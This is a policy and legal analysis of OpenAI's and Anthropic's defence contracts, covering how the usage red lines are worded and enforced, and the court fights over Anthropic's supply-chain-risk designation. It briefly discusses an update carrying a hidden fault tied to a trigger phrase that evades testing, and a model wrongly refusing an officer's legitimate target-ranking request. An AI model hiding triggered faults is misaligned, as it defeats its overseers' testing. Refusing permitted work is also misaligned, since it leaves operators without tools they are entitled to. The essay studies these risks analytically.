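The second sentence bars the system from "independently" directing autonomous weapons, but only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Since no statute bans such weapons, the scope of the ban depends mostly on Directive 3000.09, whose standard is "appropriate" human judgment. A government lawyer could argue that judgment is not the same as control, in which case the ban might cover little besides nuclear weapons, where the Department says a human stays in the loop. Astral Codex Ten notes that the US government has also called "appropriate" a "flexible term" whose meaning varies between weapons and situations.

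A drone might search a ten-kilometre square for radar vans and attack the ones it finds. If the Department had approved the drone under its directive, Department policy wouldn't require a person to control each attack, and OpenAI's model could direct the search without breaching the published sentence. OpenAI's public red line would forbid that use. In September, OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects the red lines, including "no use" of the technology to direct autonomous weapons. The published sentence forbids less than that, although unpublished terms might forbid the rest.

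The red line on high-stakes automated decisions has the same weakness, because the contract bars the model from making these decisions only where existing rules already require human approval.

The third sentence cites the directive and requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment. Howard and Versweyveld think this describes current policy and creates no contractual duty. That reading seems too strict, because courts usually prefer to give every sentence in a contract some effect, and "must undergo" sounds like a duty. But the Department would only have to do the testing that its policy already requires, and it could deploy a weapon that passed.

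### "Unconstrained" monitoring

In the next three sentences, which cover intelligence work and policing, the Department agrees to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, the main surveillance statutes, its own directives and Executive Order 12333 on intelligence activities. It may not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", or for domestic law enforcement except where the Posse Comitatus Act (which generally keeps the military out of civilian policing) and other law permit it.

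The Department already had to obey these laws. The word "unconstrained" might have added a restriction, but a programme with any rule, such as requiring a supervisor to sign off on each search, is arguably constrained. Glover reports that Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, called the wording "language that's designed to allow optionality for leadership". Shoker added that it would spare OpenAI's leaders from lying to employees if the Pentagon used the model legally without their knowledge.

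"Private" is also uncertain, since it may not cover location records that a broker sells to any buyer. Agencies have read ordinary words in unexpected ways before. According to Astral Codex Ten, a director of national intelligence denied under oath that the National Security Agency collected any data on millions of Americans. Officials used "collecting" to mean searching a database, and called adding data to it "gathering".

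Critics also doubted that the listed authorities would protect anyone. Mike Masnick, who founded the technology blog Techdirt, said one of them, an executive order, lets the NSA tap lines outside the United States that carry Americans' communications. OpenAI had already said in February that the Department considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and that the contract explicitly excluded it. The published sentences of the contract do not contain the phrase "mass domestic surveillance".

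### The March addition

The two sentences added on 2 March are stronger. Under the first, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The second records the Department's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with purchased personal data.

The law lets agencies buy and analyse much of this data, so the addition appears to forbid more than the law does. It also isn't limited to mass surveillance, so tracking one American could breach it. Because the Department put its understanding in writing, its lawyers would struggle to argue later that purchased data falls outside the ban.

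They might have a stronger argument based on the opening phrase, "Consistent with applicable laws". Tillipman thinks the phrase could either reinforce the ban or make it depend on those laws. She leans towards the second reading, which leaves interpretation to the Department. One practical argument for her reading is that, without the condition, the clause would seem to stop the military from monitoring an American spy even with a court order, and the Department is unlikely to have agreed to that. But if existing law sets the limit, the mention of purchased data adds very little, so a judge would face a problem with either reading.

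The word "intentionally" could also weaken the prohibition on domestic surveillance. Suppose a military command asks the model to search public posts and purchased location data for threats to a base in Texas, and the model returns a list of 40 local residents. The command could say that it was looking for threats and that the residents' names were incidental. Tillipman warns that unless the contract defines domestic surveillance to include foreseeable results like this, the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition".

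Some of the harshest criticism of the contract concerns only the February text. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at LawAI, wrote that the Department's only real obligation beyond following the law was to follow its own policy, which it can change. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, agreed with an OpenAI employee that most of the wording after "all lawful use" was "window dressing". This criticism still looks right for the weapons terms, whose published wording hasn't changed, but it is too harsh for the amended surveillance terms.

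### Whether the contract fixes the law at signing

OpenAI says its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the Department would have to follow today's standards even if the rules changed. A user on X asked Mulligan whether "applicable law" meant the law at signing or the law when the Department acts. She replied that OpenAI had intended the law at signing.

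The published text gives this claim little support. Only the reference to Directive 3000.09 has a full date, 25 January 2023, and that reference appears in the sentence about testing. The ban on directing weapons refers to "Department policy" with no date, so a rewritten directive would probably apply as soon as it took effect. The years given with the surveillance statutes are part of their names. Congress has amended the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 many times, and nobody thinks the contract restores the original version.

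The weapons terms are easier for the Department to change than the surveillance terms, because they rest on its own policies rather than on statutes. The Department needs Congress to change a statute, according to a correction to the Astral Codex Ten post. A critic quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) said that nothing OpenAI had released would prevent changes to the policies.

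Howard and Versweyveld argue that "lawful" in a contract normally means lawful at the time of performance. They cite *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), in which a couple lost the lifetime rail passes they had received in 1871, because Congress had since banned free passes. They also cite *United States v. Winstar* (1996), in which savings banks took over failing competitors after regulators promised them favourable accounting rules, and Congress then abolished those rules. Parties who want to fix the law at signing can use a "freezing clause", which appears mainly in international investment agreements. OpenAI hasn't published one, and experts the pair consulted couldn't recall seeing one in a US government contract.

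They are probably right about OpenAI's wording, but their cases don't show that a better-drafted promise would fail. In both cases, Congress had made the law stricter, and someone wanted to keep a benefit the new law took away. OpenAI, by contrast, is worried that the law will become looser. A promise by the Department not to use one company's product in certain ways would not limit what laws Congress could pass. The banks in *Winstar* also won. The new law stood, but the Supreme Court held that the government had broken its contracts and was liable for damages.

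Tillipman is more cautious in Washington Technology. She thinks the dated reference gives OpenAI limited support, and that there would be a real restriction if unpublished terms adopted the rules as they stood on a particular date. Mulligan's statement doesn't settle the question, because a court would consider what both parties agreed to, and the Department doesn't appear to have confirmed her reading.

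### Other transaction agreements

The Department's 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were other transaction agreements, a type of government deal that is exempt from most procurement regulations. OpenAI hasn't said what legal form its February deal takes, but The Intercept describes it as the latest version of the 2025 agreement, so it is probably an other transaction agreement too.

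Congress created this form in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, so that the new space agency, NASA, could buy technology faster. It is meant to attract companies that don't usually work for the government. *Within the Orbit of the Court of Federal Claims* (McDowell, 2022) reports that the form was once a tool of last resort but accounted for an estimated $18 billion of federal spending in 2020, and that the Department made nearly 90 per cent of the awards.

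The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook, doesn't apply to these agreements, and neither does the Contract Disputes Act. Other laws do, including the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government, and the Tucker Act, which allows some claims for money against it (Association of Corporate Counsel, 2025). Defense Acquisition University's *Contracting Cone*, a training resource for the Department's buyers, warns that these agreements are not "anything goes" instruments.

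| Question | Ordinary procurement contract | Other transaction agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides a dispute? | A government contracting officer first, then a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims | Whoever the agreement names; otherwise probably the Court of Federal Claims |
| Must the company keep working during the dispute? | Usually | Only if the agreement requires it |
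| Can the government change the terms alone? | Often, within limits | Only if the agreement allows it |
| When can the company leave? | Rarely during a dispute | When the agreement allows it |

Under ordinary contracts, the duty to keep working comes from a standard disputes clause, which Trope, in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, describes as rare in commercial deals. A developer with an other transaction agreement may therefore have more freedom to stop when it finds a breach, but no law sets out how to resolve the dispute. The Department of Defense's *Other Transactions Guide* (2023) leaves dispute procedures, termination and remedies to negotiation. It lists repayment of the government's investment and rights to software as examples of what the government might demand when an agreement ends. OpenAI hasn't published its terms on these points.

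McDowell describes a "jurisdictional black hole" for companies whose agreements don't name a court. Federal district courts can hear contract claims against the government only up to $10,000. The boards of contract appeals can hear these disputes only if both parties agree to an alternative procedure such as mediation. The Court of Federal Claims needs a basis for awarding money. McDowell thinks that court should hear the cases, and she wants Congress to require a clause that removes doubt about its jurisdiction. A 2023 training course from the Public Contracting Institute presents a similar view of the court's role.

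The same court has since called itself "the de facto forum" for bid protests over these agreements, according to Crowell & Moring's *CFC Rejects Government's "Narrow and Oversimplistic View" of Tucker Act Jurisdiction* (2025). But a bid protest concerns who should have won an award, not what the government did with the product afterwards.

Even if OpenAI got into court, it might not win much, because the court mostly awards money and a company loses very little money when a military command uses its model to track protesters. The protesters suffer the harm, but they aren't parties to the contract.

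The legal form also affects disclosure. For five years after a company submits a proposal for one of these agreements, the Department doesn't have to release the proposal under the Freedom of Information Act. The exemption also covers business plans and some technical information. It doesn't cover the signed agreement, though the government can redact that on other grounds. If a company proposed stronger limits in spring 2025 and later dropped them, the public might not find out until 2030.

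An ordinary commercial purchase would have given the developers a better starting point, because under the rules for commercial products the vendor's standard terms, including its usage policy, are the default, and the government has to negotiate for anything broader. The developers instead used other transaction agreements, in which every term is negotiable, and their customer had already decided to demand "any lawful use".

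### Terms that pass through an integrator

When an agency gets a model through an integrator, there are usually two contracts, one between the developer and the integrator and one between the integrator and the agency. The companies whose platforms carried Claude had accepted Anthropic's usage policy, but the policy bound the Department only if those companies' own contracts with the government included it. The same question arises when a cloud provider resells a model.

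The Department's guide requires security rules on handling controlled information to "flow down" to subcontractors at every level. No equivalent rule extends a developer's usage policy from the integrator to the agency, so someone has to negotiate that policy into the government's contract.

A developer that sells to the government through a reseller may be unable to enforce its licence terms, as a dispute over ordinary software shows. Avue Technologies sold licences to the government through a reseller, Carahsoft. The government's central purchasing agency reviewed Avue's licence terms and wrote them into Carahsoft's contract. Avue later claimed $41 million, alleging that the government had violated those terms, according to National Law Review. A board of contract appeals dismissed the case in January 2022 because Avue had no direct contract with the government.

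In 2024 a federal appeals court revived Avue's claim. Hogan Lovells' *Tech company that sells indirectly to government may proceed with breach claims* reports that the court held Avue had sufficiently alleged that it was a party to a procurement contract, even though it sold through a reseller. The court did not decide whether the government had broken the licence.

The Avue ruling would help an AI developer only in some arrangements. Avue's terms were part of the government's own contract. If Anthropic's policy appeared only in its agreement with Palantir, Anthropic could probably enforce it only against Palantir. The case also came under the Contract Disputes Act, which doesn't cover other transaction agreements.

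The law firm Wiley discussed two other routes in *Board of Contract Appeals Holds That Software Licensor Who Delivered Software Through GSA Reseller Cannot Pursue Claim Directly Against the Government*, written before the appeals court ruled. The integrator could bring a claim on the developer's behalf, or the developer could sue the government for copyright infringement. A copyright claim would be difficult, because the developer would have to show that the forbidden use fell outside the licence and infringed its copyright. An integrator has little reason to sue an important customer over another company's policy. Trope notes that the government also rates its contractors' performance and uses the ratings when it awards new work, so an integrator that stopped work over the policy might find it harder to win contracts later.

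No published term, including the eight sentences from OpenAI's contract, requires anyone to report a breach to the developer. The integrators' agreements with Anthropic aren't public. Even an integrator that wanted to report a breach would need someone at the developer with the clearance to hear the details.

### A suspected breach

In the earlier example, an analyst asks for the overnight addresses of phones that were at anti-war marches in Chicago. Suppose her command uses OpenAI's model, and a cleared OpenAI engineer finds the request in a log on 1 December 2026. The March addition seems to forbid the request.

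The engineer reports this to the official who manages the agreement. The Department's lawyers reply that the government bought the data legally, that the command was checking for threats to recruiting offices along the route, and that it wasn't deliberately monitoring anyone. OpenAI disagrees. To prove its case, it would need the request, the answer, evidence that the phones belonged to Americans, and evidence of the command's purpose. The engineer has seen the request and the answer, but they are secret, and the Department holds the rest.

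Cleared lawyers can argue some classified disputes before a judge, but the government could object that a trial would expose state secrets. That happened after the Department cancelled the A-12 stealth aircraft in 1991 and blamed its builders, who replied that the government had withheld what it knew about stealth technology. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court held that when secrets prevent a court from deciding such a defence, the court should leave the parties where they were before the lawsuit. By similar reasoning, a judge might refuse to decide whether the command had tracked Americans.

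OpenAI could still try to leave. It says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, "as with any contract", but it hasn't disclosed the notice periods or whether the Department would first get a chance to fix the problem. If the Department had 30 days to reply, 30 more to fix the problem, and then 180 to move its users to another model, OpenAI's model would run until 29 July 2027. According to public procurement data, the agreement expires on 15 June 2027, so OpenAI might leave sooner by declining to renew it, but the analyst would have had her list for months by either date.

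The government might also refuse to stop using the model. According to Tillipman, the Washington Post reported that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude during the Iran campaign, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep the model until it had a replacement. She concludes that termination may not be available in national-security work.

Google's departure from Project Maven is probably a more realistic example. More than 3,000 employees asked the company to cancel its contract to identify objects in drone footage. Management declined, and Trope thinks Google probably had no right to cancel. Google let the contract run out, didn't seek the next one, and later won other defence work.

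For these reasons, termination is more useful as a threat than as a remedy. The Department wouldn't want to lose a model that its staff rely on, so it might discipline the analyst and delete the list if the developer credibly threatened to terminate. But the threat is much less effective if the Department can easily switch to a supplier with weaker terms.

### What stronger terms would contain

Better wording would remove some of the doubt. A contract could apply Directive 3000.09 as it stood at signing, along with any later version that is stricter. It could define domestic surveillance to include foreseeable results, such as the 40 names in Texas, and make an exception for court-approved monitoring. It could state that the red lines override "all lawful purposes" and that the developer's filters may block lawful uses. It could also require any integrator to write the same terms into its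 own contract with the agency.

The contract would also need terms that produce evidence:

- **Log retention.** The agency keeps each request and answer for three years, with the user, the source of the data and the legal approval.
- **Audit rights.** Cleared auditors read a random sample every quarter and report the number of suspected breaches, without operational details.
- **Notice duties.** An agency, integrator or cloud provider that finds a suspected breach tells a named, cleared person at the developer within ten working days. That person may tell the company's board that a breach occurred and whether the Department has fixed it.
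- **A cleared arbiter.** A person or panel that both sides accept decides within 30 days whether a use broke the contract.

The redacted oversight section of OpenAI's amendment may contain some of these terms. An other transaction agreement is flexible enough to include all of them, and the Department suggests in its guide that officials consider alternative dispute resolution and a way to escalate disagreements. A board of contract appeals may hear such a case if both sides agree, so it could serve as the arbiter if its judges had the right clearances. McDowell warns that private procedures of this kind set no precedent and give the public little information, which would be a serious drawback here.

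The Department doesn't appear to have responded publicly to a package like this, but its officials' other statements suggest it would object to arguing with a supplier about individual cases and to sharing secrets with it. Using independent auditors could partly address these objections, especially if the auditors worked for the Department's inspector general and the developer received only their conclusions.

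The arbiter would be harder for the Department to accept. If the arbiter could suspend a use during an operation, the Department would object, with some justification, that this amounted to a supplier's veto. An arbiter who ruled only afterwards would avoid this objection, but would rule too late to help anyone the operation had harmed. The parties could also limit the arbiter to surveillance, where a delay of some weeks is less likely to put troops at risk.

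The Department might argue that three years of stored requests would be a valuable target for foreign spies. That risk is real, but the Department needs many of the same records to investigate its own mistakes. It also has reasons to want audits. Tillipman argues in Washington Technology that the government's usual ways of buying AI often leave it without adequate audit rights or transparency from its suppliers. The Department could let auditors examine its logs in return for better access to the developer's test results.

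A single developer would still struggle to win these terms. Tillipman warns that the Department's treatment of Anthropic gives other companies a strong incentive to accept whatever it demands. A contract also binds only the parties that sign it, so the Department could avoid log retention and audits by choosing a more compliant supplier, unless Congress required them by law.

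## Whether a developer's control is itself a security risk

The Department resists strong limits partly because they could make a model less dependable. A developer that could switch off a model remotely could stop its use for surveillance of protesters, but could also shut down a missile defence. Training a model to refuse certain requests doesn't require a remote switch, but it raises a similar problem.

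Suppose an officer gives a model 60 radar tracks and asks which five to shoot down first. The model declines because the request resembles the work of an autonomous weapon. The refusal enforces Anthropic's limit if software would have fired at those five without anyone checking, but it is a malfunction if the officer was going to check each one herself. The model can't distinguish the two cases, and in both the officer has no list. An override would help her, but it would also help an officer who wanted software to choose the targets without a human check.

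In 2026, two federal courts considered whether this kind of control makes a supplier a security risk. They reached opposite results under different laws and disagreed about why the Department had acted.

### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth announced on 27 February that the Department would designate Anthropic, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." Taken literally, this would have barred a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude for its accounts. Two formal designations followed on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. It didn't receive one of the underlying determinations until 19 March, according to the brief it filed in Washington (Anthropic, 2026).

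| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The defence authorisation act for 2011 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
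| Which court heard the challenge | The federal district court in northern California | The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Set aside on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September |

Under both laws, Hegseth had to find that excluding Anthropic was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. He relied on a four-page memorandum of 2 March, in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, or that a later version might contain a hidden fault.

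### The injunction and the refusal of a stay

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued a preliminary injunction, which suspends a measure while a case continues. Her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* describes an important public debate over whether the Department or a private company decides what an AI tool can safely do.

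Her injunction suspended Trump's order to federal agencies, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings and the section 3252 designation. It didn't require the Department to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully moving to other suppliers. The government appealed on 2 April, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the section 4713 designation, so contractors still couldn't use Anthropic's models on defence contracts, as MeriTalk reported. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the risk of judges managing the supply of military AI during a war, as quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The order didn't decide the merits of the case. Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, was one of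 the three judges, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

The judges' views were clearer at the hearing on 19 May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as saying that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". These worries are reasonable but apply to every large language model. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors.

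### Judge Lin's ruling of 27 August

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. By then the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could reach a model running on a classified network. It argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version and that the Department could no longer trust the company.

According to Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, section 3252 deals with covert acts such as hidden malicious code, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She observed that many defence technology suppliers could try to hide something in an update, and that Anthropic differed in having asked questions and publicly explained its refusal. She held that a supplier doesn't become a potential adversary by stubbornly insisting on its contract terms.

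She also found that the Department had skipped required steps. Hegseth told Congress that no less intrusive measure was available, but didn't discuss any that he had considered. The Department's rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The company had no chance to answer the accusations before the measures took effect, which violated its right to due process.

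Lin's most serious finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. In his announcement, Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The Department had recorded no supply-chain concern in the two years Anthropic's restrictions had been in place. Lin also doubted that officials feared sabotage, because the government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos.

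Anthropic lost only its separation-of-powers challenge to Trump's order and some claims against agencies that had done little or nothing.

Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin had given too little weight to the operational uncertainty a supplier creates when it keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential product. This is a better argument than the one about sabotage because it doesn't depend on bad faith. A commander has to plan for a possible refusal even if the supplier is honest. But on Lin's reading, section 3252 doesn't cover that problem.

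### The appeals court's ruling of 25 September

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Rao joined it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had also dropped its claim about access after deployment in this case. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. It also cited requests that Claude had refused, although Anthropic had since fixed those problems.

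The central question was what "manipulate" means. The majority took it to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. By that definition Anthropic manipulates its own product, because it admits training Claude not to do certain things. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas calling this manipulation a "certainty", not just a risk. He accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports his conclusion that the Department "reasonably feared" Anthropic would design Claude not to perform functions the Department considered authorised and necessary.

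The majority accepted that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over a system-by-system review of Claude's uses to avoid delay, expense and uncertainty. It also held that the government could hear Anthropic's objections after the designation, because officials had a legitimate need to act quickly.

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because section 3252 requires an adversary and section 4713 doesn't. The two readings of the law are therefore compatible, but the majority's account of the Department's motive differs from Lin's. The majority found that officials had acted because Anthropic refused "all lawful uses", not because of anything the company had said in public.

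Both courts noted that the Department had kept negotiating after Anthropic spoke out. The majority thought this showed that officials tolerated the company's advocacy, while Lin thought it showed that they were willing to make a deal quietly after punishing the company in public. Lin's explanation fits Hegseth's announcement better, because a dispute over one contract doesn't explain a ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic. But the majority's explanation is more plausible for the section 4713 designation it was reviewing, because the designation was narrower than that ban.

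### Henderson's dissent and the request for a rehearing

Henderson thought the majority had taken "manipulate" out of context. According to National Law Review, she argued that the word should cover only subversive or deceptive manipulation because it comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced restrictions the government disliked, even if the restrictions were lawful and the contractor acted in good faith.

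Her reading seems closer to what Congress was worried about. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it meant. The majority's definition fits the word on its own but covers a huge number of products. National Law Review gives the example of an online software company that can cut off customers for not paying, and so could "deny" the government access. Any developer that can send out updates might be covered too.

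The majority's reading still requires the defence secretary to find that excluding the supplier is necessary and that nothing less intrusive would do. But these limits look weak if a court will accept the wish for a clean break as a sufficient reason. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, criticises the ruling for adding to contractors' uncertainty.

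On 13 October Anthropic asked the same panel or the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor. It also argued that Hegseth had bypassed the law's notice requirements, that the ruling conflicted with earlier due process decisions, and that the majority had ignored evidence of retaliation. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that US companies would risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

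The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case. He noted that the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence, because federal appeals courts rarely grant requests for a rehearing by the full court. The court doesn't appear to have ruled on the request by the beginning of December, so the section 4713 designation remains in force.

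### What the rulings decide about usage policies

Neither court decided whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or in autonomous weapons, and neither ordered the Department to accept a usage policy. Lin agreed that the Department may choose its suppliers. But her ruling bars the Department from using section 3252 against a company for openly insisting on a contract limit, and from punishing the company for defending that limit in public. The D.C. Circuit's ruling allows the Department to use section 4713 against a company that trains restrictions into its model, whatever the company's motive.

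The D.C. Circuit majority relied on restrictions in the model itself, so its reasoning is hard to apply to Anthropic's two prohibitions, which were purely contractual for military customers. It is unclear whether a model that answered every request would count as "manipulated" if only the contract restricted its use. If not, a developer would reduce its risk of designation by putting its limits only in the contract.

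OpenAI did nearly the opposite, implementing its limits through trained refusals and classifiers. The majority's definition seems to fit these safeguards at least as well as it fits Anthropic's. Katsas wrote of functions that the Department considers "contractually authorized", which under OpenAI's agreement could include every lawful use that a filter might block.

The Department has given no sign that it wants to designate OpenAI. If it tried, OpenAI could argue that the Department knew about the safeguards when it signed. But if a filter later blocked something the Department badly wanted, the ruling would give officials a response they might not have had before.

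### Claude in the Iran campaign and the move to other models

Trump ordered a six-month phase-out, and on 5 March the Department's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days, by 1 September.

Central Command reportedly used Claude in the bombardment of Iran after Trump's order. The phase-out period allowed continued use, so commanders weren't necessarily disobeying him, but they were relying in a war on a product that Michael had just called an unacceptable threat to national security. Anthropic pointed out a similar contradiction in court. The Department wanted Claude for up to six more months while barring contractors from using it. Officials could reasonably answer that removing the model suddenly would have been more dangerous than keeping it.

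The campaign also tested Michael's fear that Anthropic would interfere during an operation. Anthropic was in an open dispute with the Department and had good reason to be angry, but the government never showed that the company had tried to disrupt Claude. This is good evidence that Anthropic didn't interfere but little evidence that it chose not to, because it had no access to the deployed model.

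The Department missed the 1 September deadline, and about a tenth of its classified work still used Claude on 10 September. DefenseScoop reported in a headline that month that all of the classified work would be off Claude by October. The Department later said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The move was probably complete on its main platforms but perhaps not everywhere, because some intelligence uses were reportedly exempt. No outside body appears to have confirmed the Department's statement.

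The Department therefore needed more than six months to replace one supplier, despite strong political pressure to act quickly. That supports its argument for keeping several suppliers, whether or not its treatment of Anthropic was justified.

### What refusing cost Anthropic and its customers

Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns. One partner, with a contract worth several million dollars a year, replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

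The government didn't rebut these figures, but they are the company's own forecasts of what would happen if every measure stayed in force. Lin's injunction stopped the broadest measures after a month. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. Anthropic lost much of its military business, but no lasting financial damage was visible from outside the company.

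Contractors had less choice. In California, trade associations told Lin that their members had ended contracts, frozen partnerships and faced rebuilding products that contained Claude. In Washington, four technology associations supported Anthropic in the *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026).

The remaining restriction is narrower than Hegseth's original ban, but its exact scope is unclear. A procurement rule forbids contractors to use an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract." A company that builds Claude into logistics software for the Army clearly breaks this rule, and one that uses Claude only for hospital customers doesn't. But a company might use Claude in the payroll system that pays its Army team. National Law Review says cases like this are uncertain, so some contractors may remove Anthropic's products entirely.

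Government lawyers had earlier told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Department, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. They also said the section 3252 designation didn't stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national-security system. But Lin later set that designation aside, and these assurances don't necessarily apply to the surviving designation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to keep checking for direct and indirect uses of Anthropic's technology.

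The effect of Anthropic's refusal is harder to judge. The company avoided agreeing to uses it thought wrong or unsafe, but it didn't get the Department to give them up, and the models that replaced Claude came with weaker published limits on autonomous weapons. Its lawsuits did at least put much of the dispute on the public record.

### Whether other developers are deterred

The best evidence for deterrence is that within about two months of the designations, the Department had agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. Google reportedly gave up any veto over lawful operations. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and that aim makes sense only if other companies were meant to notice. The trade associations told her that their members feared similar treatment.

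But some of these companies might have agreed anyway. xAI accepted "all lawful use" before the designation, and OpenAI signed its amendment on the day Hegseth made his announcement. Classified work is also valuable regardless of what happens to a company's competitors. The agreements show that the Department got most of what it wanted, but not how much of this was due to fear.

Some developers kept or added limits afterwards. OpenAI added its surveillance clause on 2 March and its principles in July, and two of the eight agreements reportedly mention civil liberties or human oversight. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief in Washington supporting Anthropic. On 8 October, less than two weeks after losing its appeal, Anthropic announced new public rules against targeting software.

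The most likely effect is to change how companies object. A developer can still negotiate privately, as OpenAI did over purchased data, or decline a project, as Google did with drone swarms. Refusing the Department's standard terms and then defending that decision in newspapers would be much riskier. Private negotiation may produce equally good terms, but outsiders would find it harder to tell whether it had.

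The D.C. Circuit's ruling is too recent to have had much effect on contracts. Its effect should be easier to judge when the eight suppliers negotiate renewals, or when one of them finds a use that crosses its red lines.

### Ways to make a limited model more dependable

Several measures could make a supplier's limits less dangerous to the Department. Each answers a different fear:

| Measure | Fear it answers | Problem it leaves |
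|---|---|---|
| The Department tests each version before accepting it | An update with hidden faults or unexpected refusals | Faults too rare to appear in the tests |
| The Department approves every update | A change made without its consent | Known faults remain until it approves a replacement |
| The developer lists what it trained the model to refuse | A surprise during an operation | The two sides may still disagree about the refusal |
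| The Department keeps another supplier's model ready | One model fails or its supplier leaves | Both models may refuse the same request |
| The developer promises notice before it withdraws | A sudden loss of the model | A forbidden use may continue in the meantime |
| A commander may override a refusal, and an inspector reviews it later | A refusal in an emergency | The limit no longer prevents the use |

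The Department already did the first two with Claude, and Lin relied on this when she rejected the fear of a poisoned update.

The tests can't rule out every fault, though. Suppose a new version wrongly refuses one request in 10,000. If testers try 3,000 typical requests, they have about a 26 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once, and they would need about 30,000 for a 95 per cent chance. A saboteur could make a fault harder to find by tying it to a phrase that the testers would never think to try. This part of the "black box" worry remains, and it applies equally to OpenAI, Google and xAI.

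Hegseth has also made testing harder by asking for new models within 30 days of their public release. The Department probably can't test models very thoroughly and also deploy them very quickly. It would reduce this conflict by keeping a tested older version available while it examines the new one.

A list of trained refusals would help with the problem in the D.C. Circuit's ruling. If the officer with 60 radar tracks knew in advance that the model wouldn't rank targets, she could use other software instead of discovering the limit during an attack. The developer could supply test prompts with the list, and the Department could run them on its own computers without revealing any operation. The list would never be complete, because models also refuse requests that nobody trained them to refuse.

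Amodei had already offered to keep Claude available during a transition, which is close to the promise of notice in the table. The Department also depends less on any one supplier because it uses several. With a transition period and other suppliers in place, a developer's withdrawal would be expensive and inconvenient but probably not dangerous.

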